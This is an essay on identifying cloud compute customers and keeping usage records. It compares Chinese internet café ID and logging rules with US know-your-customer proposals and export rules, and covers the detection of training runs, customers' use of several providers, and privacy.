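Restricted use has no real equivalent in a café, which either admitted a customer or turned them away. It could easily become a loophole, because a customer might do a lot of computing while the provider was still trying to verify their identity. The proposal dealt with this partly by requiring each provider to tell Commerce every year how many accounts belonged to foreign customers it had not verified, and when it planned to shut off those accounts. Providers might undercount, but Commerce would at least have had a regular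 figure for failed checks, which the Chinese inspection statistics lack.

The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who either exercised "substantial control" over the customer or owned or controlled at least 25 percent of it. If five partners each owned 20 percent of a company, none would meet the ownership threshold, but a partner who ran the company would still count because of the control test. Customers had to report new beneficial owners, and providers had to recheck the information from time to time. A company can change owners while its account stays open, a problem café clerks did not face because their customers were individuals.

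Foreign resellers would have had to run CIPs of their own. The American provider would have had to make sure they did, and to give Commerce a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request. If it knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

If the cloud company in the Malaysian example is American, its reseller in Singapore would have to identify the software firm. The cloud company would have to supervise the reseller, but might not learn much about the firm. If the cloud company is Malaysian and the data hall is in Malaysia, the proposal would not have applied to any of them, but the November 2026 rule does because its coverage depends on the chips.

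The proposal would also have let Commerce exempt a provider from the identity checks if it ran a good enough programme for detecting and stopping abuse. Commerce would take into account whether the provider helped with investigations. The exemption makes sense for hacking, which a provider may be able to spot from how an account behaves. It makes less sense for export controls, because a Chinese company training an ordinary language model may behave exactly like a Canadian one.

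As of late 2026, there is no sign that Commerce ever finished the rule, so the most detailed American plan for identifying cloud customers appears to be a draft that nobody has to follow. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not enacted. The November 2026 rule amends the export regulations, while the cloud proposal would have added to a different part of the Commerce Department's rules. The proposal also rested on two presidential orders. Donald Trump revoked one of them, Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, in January 2025. The other, issued in January 2021 at the end of Trump's first term, began the plan for identity checks on cloud accounts.

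### The user, the customer and the owner

When an internet café clerk in Guangzhou swiped a customer's ID card, the person at the keyboard was also the person paying, and in most cases was acting for nobody else. One check therefore identified the user, the customer and whoever controlled the customer. With rented compute, these can be three different parties. For example, an engineer in one country may type the commands, while a company in a second country signs the contract and a parent company in a third decides what the engineer works on.

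The customer is usually the easiest of the three to identify because it signs a contract, pays bills and has a registration number. The 2024 proposal defined the customer as whoever contracts for the account, and most of the information it required was about that party.

The user is harder to identify than the customer, since a provider may see only a log-in name and an internet address. If the customer runs an app, the app company can check its users much more easily than the provider can, and some AI developers do this. The November 2026 rule doesn't require anyone to identify the person at the keyboard, although it still covers a listed company that gets its computing power through someone else.

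To decide who controls the customer, BIS uses the ultimate-parent test, which depends on where the company at the top of the chain of ownership has its headquarters. If that is in China or another listed place, the customer counts as a listed company, however many companies lie in between. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, since the rules on buying chips already use the same test.

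The 2024 proposal called for identifying the individuals who own a customer, whereas the 2026 rule requires identifying where its ultimate parent is headquartered. A subsidiary of a Shenzhen company could answer questions about individual owners truthfully without revealing the link to Shenzhen if nobody owns 25 percent of the parent, or if the parent's founder has a Canadian passport and lives in Singapore. A provider that copied the 2024 questions would therefore need to add one about the ultimate parent.

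The test is hard to apply in some cases. In a fifty-fifty joint venture between a Malaysian company and a Chinese one, neither is obviously the ultimate parent. A company can also move its headquarters out of China, and it may be unclear whether its decision-makers have moved too. BIS seems to have expected some of this, because it tells data centres and chip exporters to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed places, which is wider than the test itself. A Chinese investor with 15 percent of a company would not normally be its ultimate parent, but the stake is a good reason to ask more questions.

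The same test can also help a company, because an American ultimate parent exempts it from the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and the other three added countries. This gives companies a reason to claim American ownership falsely, so a provider or exporter has to verify those claims as well as check for Chinese parents.

### A Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen

Suppose the software firm in the Malaysian example is registered in Singapore and has an office and twenty employees there. All its shares belong to a holding company in a country that does not publish shareholders' names. The holding company belongs to a company headquartered in Shenzhen, whose largest shareholder owns 18 percent. The firm wants to rent 900 H100s, enough to put the data centre over the threshold.

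The holding company is a shell company, meaning it has no staff or business of its own and exists to own things. Shell companies are legal and very common. Investors use them to pool money or to keep one project's debts separate from another's, so a provider that finds one in the chain has more checking to do but can conclude little else.

The firm would pass a document check because it has a real certificate of incorporation, a real office and directors with real passports. If the provider also asked for the firm's share register, it would learn the name of the holding company. If it stopped there, it would record the customer as Singaporean.

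The provider could also ask for an ownership certificate, a signed statement from the firm about who owns it. Its usefulness depends heavily on the wording. If the provider asks only for individuals who own 25 percent or more, the firm can truthfully answer that there are none. If the provider asks where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, an honest firm will write "Shenzhen", but a dishonest one will write "Singapore". The false statement may be useful to a prosecutor later, but the provider won't know it is false when it receives the certificate.

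In an independent ownership search, the provider or a firm it hires checks sources the customer does not control. If the Shenzhen company is listed on a stock exchange, its annual report may name the Singapore firm as a subsidiary. Company registers might show that the two share directors. If the Shenzhen company is private and careful, the search may get no further than the holding company.

| Check | What it would probably show | What it could miss |
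| --- | --- | --- |
| Document check | A real Singapore company, and perhaps the holding company's name | Everyone above the holding company |
| Ownership certificate | The parent in Shenzhen, if the form asks about it and the firm is honest | The parent, if the firm lies |
| Independent ownership search | The parent in Shenzhen, if it has left public traces | A private parent behind an unpublished share register |

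If a search finds nothing, the provider still doesn't know who owns the holding company and can't conclude that the firm is Singaporean. The reasonable next step is to require the firm to produce the holding company's share register, and to refuse to rent it the 900 chips until it does. An honest firm can usually get that document from its owner. This puts the work on the firm, which already knows who owns it, just as the café rules made customers bring their own identity cards.

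Banks have long faced a similar problem, and their rules separate certifying a company's owners from verifying them. Under a US Treasury rule that took effect in 2018, a company opening an account had to certify who its beneficial owners were. The bank had to verify those people's identities, for example by looking at a passport, but it did not have to prove that they owned the company unless it knew of a reason to doubt the certification. A bank could therefore have a "verified beneficial owner" on file with only the customer's word that the person owned the company.

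The 2024 cloud proposal has much the same ambiguity. It called for providers to verify "the identity of" beneficial owners, which a provider could read as checking their passports but not their shareholdings. The 2026 rule seems to require more. A provider that relied on a certificate but ignored, say, invoices paid from Shenzhen would be in a weak position, because officials can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge.

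Public cases do not yet show how well such checks work on compute customers. Megaspeed is still only under suspicion, and a document check would presumably have confirmed that it had an office in Singapore, which nobody disputes.

Jiangxi took the identity check away from café staff because they had a reason to get it wrong. The same reasoning suggests that the ownership search should be done by someone other than the provider's sales team, such as a specialist firm or the government. BIS could also publish the ultimate parents it has already identified, so that a hundred providers would not each have to investigate the same Singapore firm. The list would always be out of date, since registering a new company takes much less time than investigating one, but it would catch companies that hadn't tried to hide their ownership.

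### When almost every alarm is false

Ownership searches take time, so a large provider would probably screen its customers automatically first and investigate only those the system flags. Suppose it has 1,000,000 customers, and listed companies secretly control 100 of them. Suppose also that the system flags 99 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others.

It will find 99 of the 100. It will also flag 1 percent of the remaining 999,900, which is 9,999 innocent customers. The provider ends up with 10,098 flags, of which 99 are correct:

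99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

About one flag in a hundred is correct, even though the system correctly classifies 99 percent of customers of concern and 99 percent of everyone else. Customers of concern are so rare that wrongly flagged customers far outnumber them.

If a human review takes two hours, clearing the flags takes about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for ten people. Amazon could easily afford to hire them, but a small cloud company could not. The reviews would also delay innocent customers, and a start-up that has to wait three weeks for approval may rent from a less careful provider instead.

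Cutting false alarms would help much more than raising the detection rate, since the system already finds 99 of the 100. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the provider would wrongly flag about 1,000 customers, and one flag in eleven would be right. A second check on the customers the original system flagged would also help. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 98 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. But the mistakes probably aren't independent, because a well-built shell company that passes one check is likely to pass the next.

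Café clerks had much less of this problem. Judging age by appearance is crude, but even a crude test can work well when what it is meant to detect is common, and teenagers made up a large share of the people who wanted to get into cafés. A clerk who asked every young-looking customer for a card would have been right quite often.

Providers can raise the share of customers of concern among the accounts they screen by screening only large ones. Suppose 2,000 of the million customers rent enough chips to matter, and 50 of the 100 customers of concern are among them. The same system would then produce about 50 correct flags and 20 wrong ones, which a small team could investigate in a month. Egan and Heim proposed a similar scheme for a small number of large customers.

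The November rule makes it risky to ignore small accounts, because BIS adds up the computing power that a data centre supplies to all its listed customers. H100s usually come in servers of eight. If 95 customers with parents in China each rent one server, they have 760 chips in total, three more than the threshold allows, yet none of them would look large enough to investigate. A data centre that wants to know its total therefore has to ask every customer where its ultimate parent is headquartered, even if it runs independent searches only on the biggest accounts and the answers that look wrong.

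## Keeping usage records and spotting large training runs

An identity check shows who a customer is, but not what they do with the service. To find that out later, an investigator needs records that the café or compute provider made during use.

### The café's log

In China Daily's English version, Article 23 of the State Council's Decree 363 required internet cafés to record "relevant log-on information" but did not define the term. Cafés had to keep these records for 60 days without changing or deleting them, and hand them over when the culture department or the police made a lawful inquiry.

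Cafés usually recorded usage with management software. Typically, a small program on each customer's computer kept the screen locked, and a main program at the counter unlocked it after the clerk entered or swiped an identity card. The main program stored the card number, the computer's number, and the times the customer logged on and off. Cafés charged by the hour, so they needed most of this information anyway.

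Other articles required customers' computers to connect through the café's local network, not directly to the internet, so one machine could in principle observe all the traffic. Cafés had to use "technical management measures", and to stop and report customers who spread banned material, gambled or broke into other computers. Cafés also could not switch off technical safety measures without permission.

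If a log shows that someone logged on to computer 23 with a particular card at 7:02 p.m. and left at 9:40, it proves that somebody used the card there, but not that the card's owner did, as the Obama card in Jinan showed. Suppose the police want to know who posted a message from the café at 8:15. If 60 customers were online then and shared one internet address, the log gives the police 60 names. If the café also recorded which computer contacted which website, they might have only one or two.

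### What a compute provider can record

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues used interviews and company privacy policies to examine what large and small compute providers know about their customers. They found that providers already keep a good deal of useful information for billing and maintenance.

| Record | Do providers keep it? | What it can show | Can a customer falsify it? |
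| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who holds the account | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly, if at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Whether chips are working together, and how hard | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
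| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | The kind and amount of work | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, settings | No | What the customer is computing | Providers do not normally see it |

A provider's records therefore resemble a café log without the browsing history. They are much more informative than such a log, because the amount of computing a customer uses helps indicate what the customer is doing. Someone who spends three hours in a café could be playing a game, applying for a job or writing a political essay. Very few activities need 30,000 connected chips for three months, and the most likely one is training a large AI model.

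### Egan and Heim's threshold

Egan and Heim's 2023 KYC proposal would cover compute providers with enough chips for a customer to pass a set threshold of total computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). They suggested starting at roughly the amount OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. They also left room to cover companies that train models on their own chips, since a developer could otherwise avoid the scheme by becoming its own provider.

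The government would review the threshold regularly. Better algorithms might let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which would be a reason to lower the threshold. If society became better at coping with such models, the government could raise it.

A provider can calculate a customer's total FLOP by multiplying their chip-hours by the speed of the chip. Egan and Heim suggested warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If the provider had not finished its checks when the customer reached the threshold, it would cut the customer off. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less compute than a leading AI developer.

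Providers would keep records of the customers they had served or refused above the threshold, but would report to the government only those that matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include being on the Entity List (a US list of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions), strong links to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than the leading models of the day needed.

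The total compute on a customer's bill is only an upper limit on the size of its largest training run. Egan and Heim note that development can take two to four times the compute of the final run, because developers experiment first. A customer that uses 10^26 FLOP over a year may therefore have trained nothing larger than 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider has to ask the customer how large the run actually was.

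### How many chips a large run needs

A common legal threshold for large training runs is 10^26 FLOP. According to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Joe Biden's revoked AI order used it for developer reporting, and California's SB 53 uses it now. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

An H100 can do about 989 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that a training run gets 40 percent of that speed (its "utilisation") and lasts 90 days:

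989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip

90 days ≈ 7.78 × 10^6 seconds

10^26 / (3.96 × 10^14 × 7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 32,500 chips

Over 2,160 hours, 32,500 chips use about 70 million chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the customer would pay $140 million.

The figure of 32,500 chips depends on the assumed utilisation and chip speed. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours and, by Rahman's figure, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which works out at 33 percent utilisation. Heim and colleagues estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. Lowering utilisation to 34 percent would raise the 32,500 figure only to about 38,000, so their estimate implies a slower chip as well. On any of these assumptions, the customer needs tens of thousands of chips.

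The table below shows how many H100s each known model would need for a 90-day training run at 40 percent utilisation, regardless of which chips its developer used. It uses Rahman's figures for the models, two of which are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation.

| Training run | Total FLOP | H100s for 90 days | Chip-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 760 H100s running for 90 days | 2.3 × 10^24 | 760 | 1.6 million |
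| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 2.3 million |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6,800 | 15 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 12,400 | 27 million |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 21,500 | 46 million |
| A run at the 10^26 threshold | 10^26 | 32,500 | 70 million |

A provider can notice the runs at the bottom of the table without special software, because customers who want 20,000 connected chips have to negotiate with a sales team and often wait for the provider to find the capacity. An order for 1,100 chips is big for a small cloud company, but Amazon or Microsoft could easily treat it as ordinary business.

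A cluster just over the limit in the November 2026 rule (first row) would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A provider that watched only for runs of that size would therefore do little to enforce the November rule, which applies to much smaller amounts of computing. It would also have missed GPT-5, if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

### Four roles for the provider

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles. As a securer, a provider protects its data centres and its customers' models from theft. As a record keeper, it stores information about customers and how they use the chips. As a verifier, it checks what customers say about themselves and their work. As an enforcer, it can limit or cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

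Chinese internet cafés had versions of most of these duties, but a café clerk could spot a violation by looking at a screen, while a compute provider usually has to infer one from indirect evidence.

Heim and colleagues describe a process in which a customer who rents enough chips for a large run first declares what it will use them for. The provider then compares the declaration with its own measurements and asks the customer to explain any mismatch. For example, if a customer says it is training several small models, the provider can check whether all the rented chips are exchanging data as they would to train a single model. Providers would tell the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

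This gives providers a lot of discretion, and some have a stake in the customer's success. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent chips from them. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that providers and developers with such close ties have an unusually strong reason to collude on false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers.

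### The training report in the 2024 proposal

The Department of Commerce's proposed cloud rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have left less to the provider's judgement. It would have required American providers to report training by foreign customers if a transaction "results or could result" in a large AI model that someone could use for malicious cyber activity, such as finding software flaws or automating attacks.

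The provider had to report within 15 days of the transaction, or of learning about it. A foreign reseller had 15 days to report to its American provider, which had to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If the customer started a 90-day run immediately, Commerce would learn of it by day 15, or by day 30 if the customer used a reseller. The government could still step in before the model was finished, which it could not do if it saw a log only after an incident.

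The report would give nearly the same identity details as the opening check, plus the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. The provider would also have to describe any serious security breaches in the previous four years and how the trained model was protected against theft.

Commerce included examples to clarify some awkward cases. If an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, it must report if it has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits for a covered model. A run that starts out too small to report becomes reportable if changes during the run make it large or capable enough. If an American company trains a model for a foreign customer in a building it doesn't own, that company must report the run, not the building's owner.

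The proposal did not say how large a model had to be. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions later, and said only that they might include an amount of compute. Because of the words "could result", a low threshold might have produced a report on nearly every big foreign customer, since anyone who rents enough chips could train a large model with them. Commerce could have sorted through a few dozen such reports a year, but several thousand would have made the ones it wanted hard to find.

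### Telling training from other work

Chip-hours alone don't show whether a customer was training a model or running a finished one, but software can help check what the customer says. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

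Rahman and Tajdari later got better results in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), using nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference (running a finished model) and work unrelated to AI. In 98.2 percent of cases, their classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training a model. It wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work, so a provider with 1,000 large customers not training models would wrongly suspect about 31 of them.

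Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest cases, where the researchers disguised the training in ways that were new to the classifier. Those cases matter most for enforcement, because honest customers have no reason to disguise their work. The researchers also tested at most eight chips at a time, while a large training run uses thousands.

Providers control the software that collects these readings. The readings are adequate if only the customer is under suspicion, but a dishonest provider could change them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead measured a chip's power supply with an external probe. They told training, inference and other computing apart with 97 percent accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training. A detector trained on other disguises caught at least 99 percent of the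 training under three of them. It caught 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, and at least 98 percent once they added a special rule. They tested only one H200, and an inspector would need access to the building to attach a probe.

A meter on a whole data centre would be easier to install than thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests this approach on simulated data. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without a main training run. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a data centre that only served finished models would set off about three false alarms a day. The method is much more accurate over a full day, when it detected at least 87 percent of runs even under the best disguise the researchers found, with a false-alarm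 rate of 0.1 percent. But it works by detecting a regular rhythm in the power supply, so other work with a similar rhythm also triggers it. No one has yet shown that it works on a real data centre.

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes number format as an unreliable way for a provider to tell training from inference. Developers have trained large models with eight-bit numbers, even though people sometimes assume that training needs more precise numbers than inference does.

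Another approach is to check whether a customer is running the work it declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests detectors on five-second recordings of the current supplied to a chip, including one detector built without any examples of training runs. Such a detector only has to flag work that differs from the customer's description, so its designers don't need to anticipate every way of disguising a training run. It could also flag innocent changes, such as a customer installing a new version of a model.

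None of the 2026 studies tests whether a provider could distinguish training a language model from training a recommender system, which the November rule exempts. The older classifier of ten designs comes closer to that task. But some recommenders now use the same kind of neural network as language models, and telling the two apart by their power readings may be very hard. A provider would probably do better to ask the customer for evidence, such as a description of the product that uses the model.

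### Fine-tuning and finished models

Much of the work that worries governments needs far less compute than training a large model from scratch. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model a little further for a particular purpose. Rahman cites one proposed international agreement that would ban fine-tuning runs above 10^23 FLOP. Biden's order used the same figure for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

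At 40 percent utilisation, a training run of 10^23 FLOP takes 90 days on 33 H100s, or about four days on 760. It uses around 70,000 chip-hours and costs $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Thousands of ordinary businesses could place such an order, so a provider could infer almost nothing from its size. The provider would have to learn the purpose from the customer, or leave models trained at this scale to other safeguards, as Egan and Heim suggest.

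Their proposal also leaves out inference. That was easier to defend in 2023, when training was the main reason to rent a large cluster. Running thousands of copies of a finished model to attack computer networks also takes a lot of compute, without training anything. Heim and colleagues point out that the amount of compute used for inference roughly indicates how many copies are running and how fast. The November rule avoids the problem by counting the computing power a data centre supplies, whatever the customer does with it.

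The line between training and inference has also blurred. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and then learns from the results. Generating those attempts is inference, so a chip may spend much of a training run doing what it would do for an ordinary user. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* counts a five-second recording as training only if it contains at least one complete update of the model, and excludes recordings of partial updates from its detection rates. Reinforcement learning could produce many recordings with no update at all, so a provider would need to examine longer periods.

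### Customers who use several providers

A provider can only count the chip-hours it rents out itself. Suppose a developer uses 30 million chip-hours at one company, 25 million at a second and 20 million at a third. The total exceeds the 70 million needed for a 10^26 run, but each provider sees less than half of that. The developer might have an innocent reason for splitting the work, such as a shortage of chips, or it might be trying to stay below a threshold, as some bank customers do when they break up a large deposit to avoid a report.

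Heim and colleagues think developers of the largest models would find it difficult to avoid detection by splitting a training run among providers. If the threshold is slightly above the compute used for today's best models, and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to divide the work among more than ten providers. Few companies have enough spare chips to take on a share that large. The argument is much weaker for smaller runs, because many more companies can supply 1,000 H100s than 10,000. Rahman also finds that developers can now train large models across scattered sites, although less efficiently.

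The usual proposal is for providers to pool their records. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information about customers who may be buying compute from several of them. Competitors who exchange customer details could break US antitrust law, so they want official guidance on what is allowed. They also mention private set intersection, which lets two companies identify the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The government could instead collect the usage totals itself. Beijing did something like this with internet cafés when its photo machines sent customers' scans to a single city agency.

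Chinese officials could match records from different cafés by identity card number, but companies have no equally reliable identifier. If a developer rented chips through three subsidiaries with different names, a search for identical names would not connect them. Many companies have a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code used in financial markets, but each subsidiary has its own. Providers would need to record each customer's ultimate parent in a standard form before they could add up the parent's chip-hours. The total therefore depends on the ownership checks, and a shell company that conceals its parent from those checks will also keep its chip-hours out of the total.

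It would help if the chips kept records as well. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes chips that regularly save a snapshot of the model they are training, which inspectors could look for on a random sample of chips. Spreading a run over more chips, each working for less time, would not lower the chance that inspectors find it, because the larger number of chips carrying evidence would make up for the shorter time each spends on the run. But inspectors would have to be able to sample all those chips, including any in countries that had not agreed to inspections.

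### Sixty days is too short

Café logs recorded sessions that lasted a few hours, so 60 days gave the police time to make inquiries after most incidents. A large training run can last longer than 60 days. If a provider kept chip-hour records for only that long, its records on the last day of a 90-day run would cover two-thirds of the work. A run of 10^26 FLOP would look like one of 6.7 × 10^25, well below the threshold.

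Investigators may also need training records months after a model's release, because its dangerous abilities might become clear only then. A provider that kept records for only 60 days would no longer have them. US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years, which is a more sensible starting point for compute.

The records would be easy to store. Logging one line per chip per hour for a 10^26-operation run would produce 70 million lines, or about seven gigabytes at 100 bytes each, which would fit on a phone. Taking nine readings a second from each chip, as in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, would produce roughly nine terabytes at four bytes a reading. A few hard drives could hold that, for a tiny fraction of the run's $140 million cost.

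The stronger objection to keeping everything for five years is that some detailed readings from the chips could reveal things about a customer's data, as Heim and colleagues warn. Chip-hour totals are much less sensitive and are also the hardest records for customers to falsify. A provider could keep the totals for five years and delete the detailed readings some months after a run ends, unless an investigator has asked for them.

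## Limiting who may see the records and why

A compute provider that keeps chip-hour totals for five years has a long record of what its customers have been building. Chinese internet cafés kept much less information, and for a much shorter time, but the police could see it almost on demand. Compute customers have good reason to want stricter rules on access.

### What the Chinese government wanted café logs for

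Chinese officials defended the café rules as a way to prevent fires, protect minors and fight crime. The customer log did nothing to prevent fires, but it helped protect minors because an inspector could still find out a week later whom the café had let in. That mattered more after 2010, when the government announced that cafés admitting three or more minors would lose their licences, according to an AFP story on China Digital Times, a website that tracks Chinese censorship.

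Crime was a stronger reason to keep logs. If a thief emptied someone's bank account from a café, the police could get a name from the log. *Throttling Dissent* (Earp, 2013), a report for the American human-rights group Freedom House, says the Chinese authorities justified real-name registration in general as a way to fight cybercrime.

Police could also use the logs for political purposes. Radio Free Asia describes a 2010 government policy paper that banned online content that "subverts state power" or "disrupts social stability", and notes that dissidents had gone to prison on similar charges. Decree 363 required cafés to report customers who spread banned material. Police could therefore request the same log under the same article whether they were looking for a thief or the author of a political essay. Activists told Radio Free Asia that the government used the café rules to limit what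 people could read online, as well as to protect minors. They were partly guessing at motives, but the duties listed in the decree support their claim.

Decree 363 required a "lawful inquiry" before a café handed over its records, but in practice this was a weak safeguard. Earp reports that Chinese internet providers had to give user information to the authorities on request, without a judge's approval and without telling the user. The decree also required cafés to keep records for at least 60 days but set no deadline for deleting them.

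### What the police did with them

There is good evidence that the authorities could watch cafés directly. Radio Free Asia reported in 2011 that, besides Beijing's photo machines, cafés in some regions had to connect their surveillance cameras to a channel that the provincial government monitored. Earp cites an earlier report of café cameras sending pictures to local police stations. When the police have to ask for a log, the café at least knows they are interested in a customer, but a live camera feed lets them watch without asking.

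Chinese newspapers have often carried stories of police catching fugitives who had just swiped their identity cards at an internet café. These stories are plausible, since a computer can compare a card number with a list of wanted people in seconds. But the stories usually come from the police, who have no reason to publicise searches that found nothing or led them to the wrong person.

Political arrests that clearly began with a café log are much harder to find. Earp mentions Cao Haibo, a café employee sentenced to eight years in prison in 2012 for promoting democracy online, but does not link the arrest to café records. The shortage of cases is only weak evidence that police didn't use logs this way, because political trials were often closed and police seldom explained how they had found someone.

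Police could also have used café logs to complete an investigation that began elsewhere. Earp cites an academic study which found that searching for banned words on Baidu, China's main search engine, sent the user's internet address to a site in Shanghai connected with the police ministry. She warns that such systems are hard to verify. If the address belonged to a café, the police would still have needed the café's log to get the user's name.

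Earp argues that harsh sentences made the wider public censor itself. Reporters Without Borders counted 69 people in Chinese jails for online activity in February 2013, out of 564 million internet users, so any such effect came more from fear than from the odds of arrest. Nobody seems to have measured what café customers stopped doing once they had to swipe a card. The number of café users rose in 2010, but that doesn't show whether they changed what they did online. People who came to play World of Warcraft lost little by giving their names, and a customer who wanted to expose a corrupt official might have kept coming but only played games.

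In 2011, police in central Beijing told cafés, restaurants and other places with public Wi-Fi to buy monitoring software costing about $3,100. China Digital Times reports that many owners shut down their networks instead. Earp reports that others ignored the order and nothing happened to them.

### Italy, India and South Korea

Democracies have also required cafés to identify their customers. Italy adopted an anti-terrorism decree within three weeks of the London bombings of July 2005. Anyone who offered the public internet access on their premises, including a bar with Wi-Fi, needed a licence from the local police chief and had to copy each user's identity document. They also had to record the date, time and type of service, but not the content of communications. Italy's communications police could get these records on request, but prosecutors and other police had to follow the code of criminal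 procedure.

The Italian licence requirement was due to expire at the end of 2007. The government extended it three times, by a year each time, amid growing complaints that it was holding back public Wi-Fi. The government dropped the identity check at the end of 2010, although the national anti-mafia prosecutor, Pietro Grasso, warned that this would let criminals hide among unidentified users. A 2013 law confirmed that businesses offering Wi-Fi did not have to identify anyone. There appear to be no public figures on how many investigations the records had helped, so neither side could show it was right.

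India's cyber café rules of April 2011 required cafés to keep a copy of each customer's identity document and a log of names, addresses, computers and times for at least a year. Cafés also had to store the history of websites visited. Every month they had to send the customer log to an agency that the state government chose, whether or not the agency suspected anyone. Partitions between computers could be no higher than four and a half feet. The police had some reason to want these records, because in May 2008 a group calling itself the Indian Mujahideen had used a café near Delhi to email a claim of responsibility for bombings in Jaipur.

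As written, India's national rules gave the government more information about ordinary customers than China's did. The Indian rules have no expiry date, and no court appears to have struck them down. India's Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to privacy in 2017, which would help anyone who challenged the rules, but smartphones have probably left few people with a reason to do so. As in Italy, there seem to be no figures on what the logs achieved.

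South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down a similar rule for websites in 2012. The rule, in force from 2007, required large sites to verify the identity of people who posted on them. In 2011, hackers stole the national registration numbers of 35 million people. The court found that malicious posts had not decreased and that users had moved to foreign sites.

Courts can therefore protect users, but only if someone brings a case. Because Italy's rule had an expiry date, the government had to defend it every year, even if no one sued. A law on compute could easily include an expiry date too.

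### The privacy case against the 2024 cloud proposal

The American cloud proposal never reached a court, but critics argued in public comments that parts of it were illegal. Their best legal argument concerned the reports on large training runs. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the US government generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to force a company that sells storage or processing to the public to hand over customer records. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) argues that the proposal would have made providers break this law by requiring them to send customers' names, addresses and payment details to Commerce without any of these. Commerce was relying on its general emergency powers, which in the group's view could not override such a specific law.

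Salgado and Litt make the same objection in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (2024). Salgado used to run law enforcement and information security at Google, and Litt was the top lawyer for the US director of national intelligence, so the objection did not come only from people who distrust surveillance.

Complying with the Act would have protected customers only a little. The government can get basic customer details with a subpoena, which some agencies can issue without a judge. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, point out that the Act also lets the government obtain, without a warrant, some of the content users store. They want to replace its exceptions with a single warrant rule.

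The identity checks would not have broken the Act, as the Center for Democracy & Technology accepts, but they would have affected far more people. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone. Foreigners can get American driving licences, so a US citizen might have had to show a passport to rent a server. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud and web-hosting companies, said Commerce should not make everyone "get a license to use the Internet". It also thought the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to cover blogging platforms. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, argued that Commerce had no authority to make providers collect data on transactions solely between Americans.

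For foreign customers, providers would have had to keep identity details and a record of each log-in for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. If someone used an account for ten years, the provider could have had to keep all ten years of log-ins for two more. The Center for Democracy & Technology worried about journalists and dissidents in particular, and said that such collections would attract the hackers the proposal was meant to stop. That hacking risk seems realistic, given the 35 million numbers stolen in South Korea.

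Critics also doubted that the checks would work. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2023 report in which the president's telecommunications security advisers concluded that verifying foreign customers' identities was unlikely to reduce abuse of American infrastructure. If that is right, even a small loss of privacy is hard to justify.

The proposal's list of "malicious" uses of AI included generating or spreading "disinformation or misinformation". Hacking is a crime almost everywhere, but governments disagree about what counts as misinformation, and China's café rules banned spreading rumours. I doubt Commerce meant to police opinions, but a later administration could have used those words to ask who was training a model it disliked.

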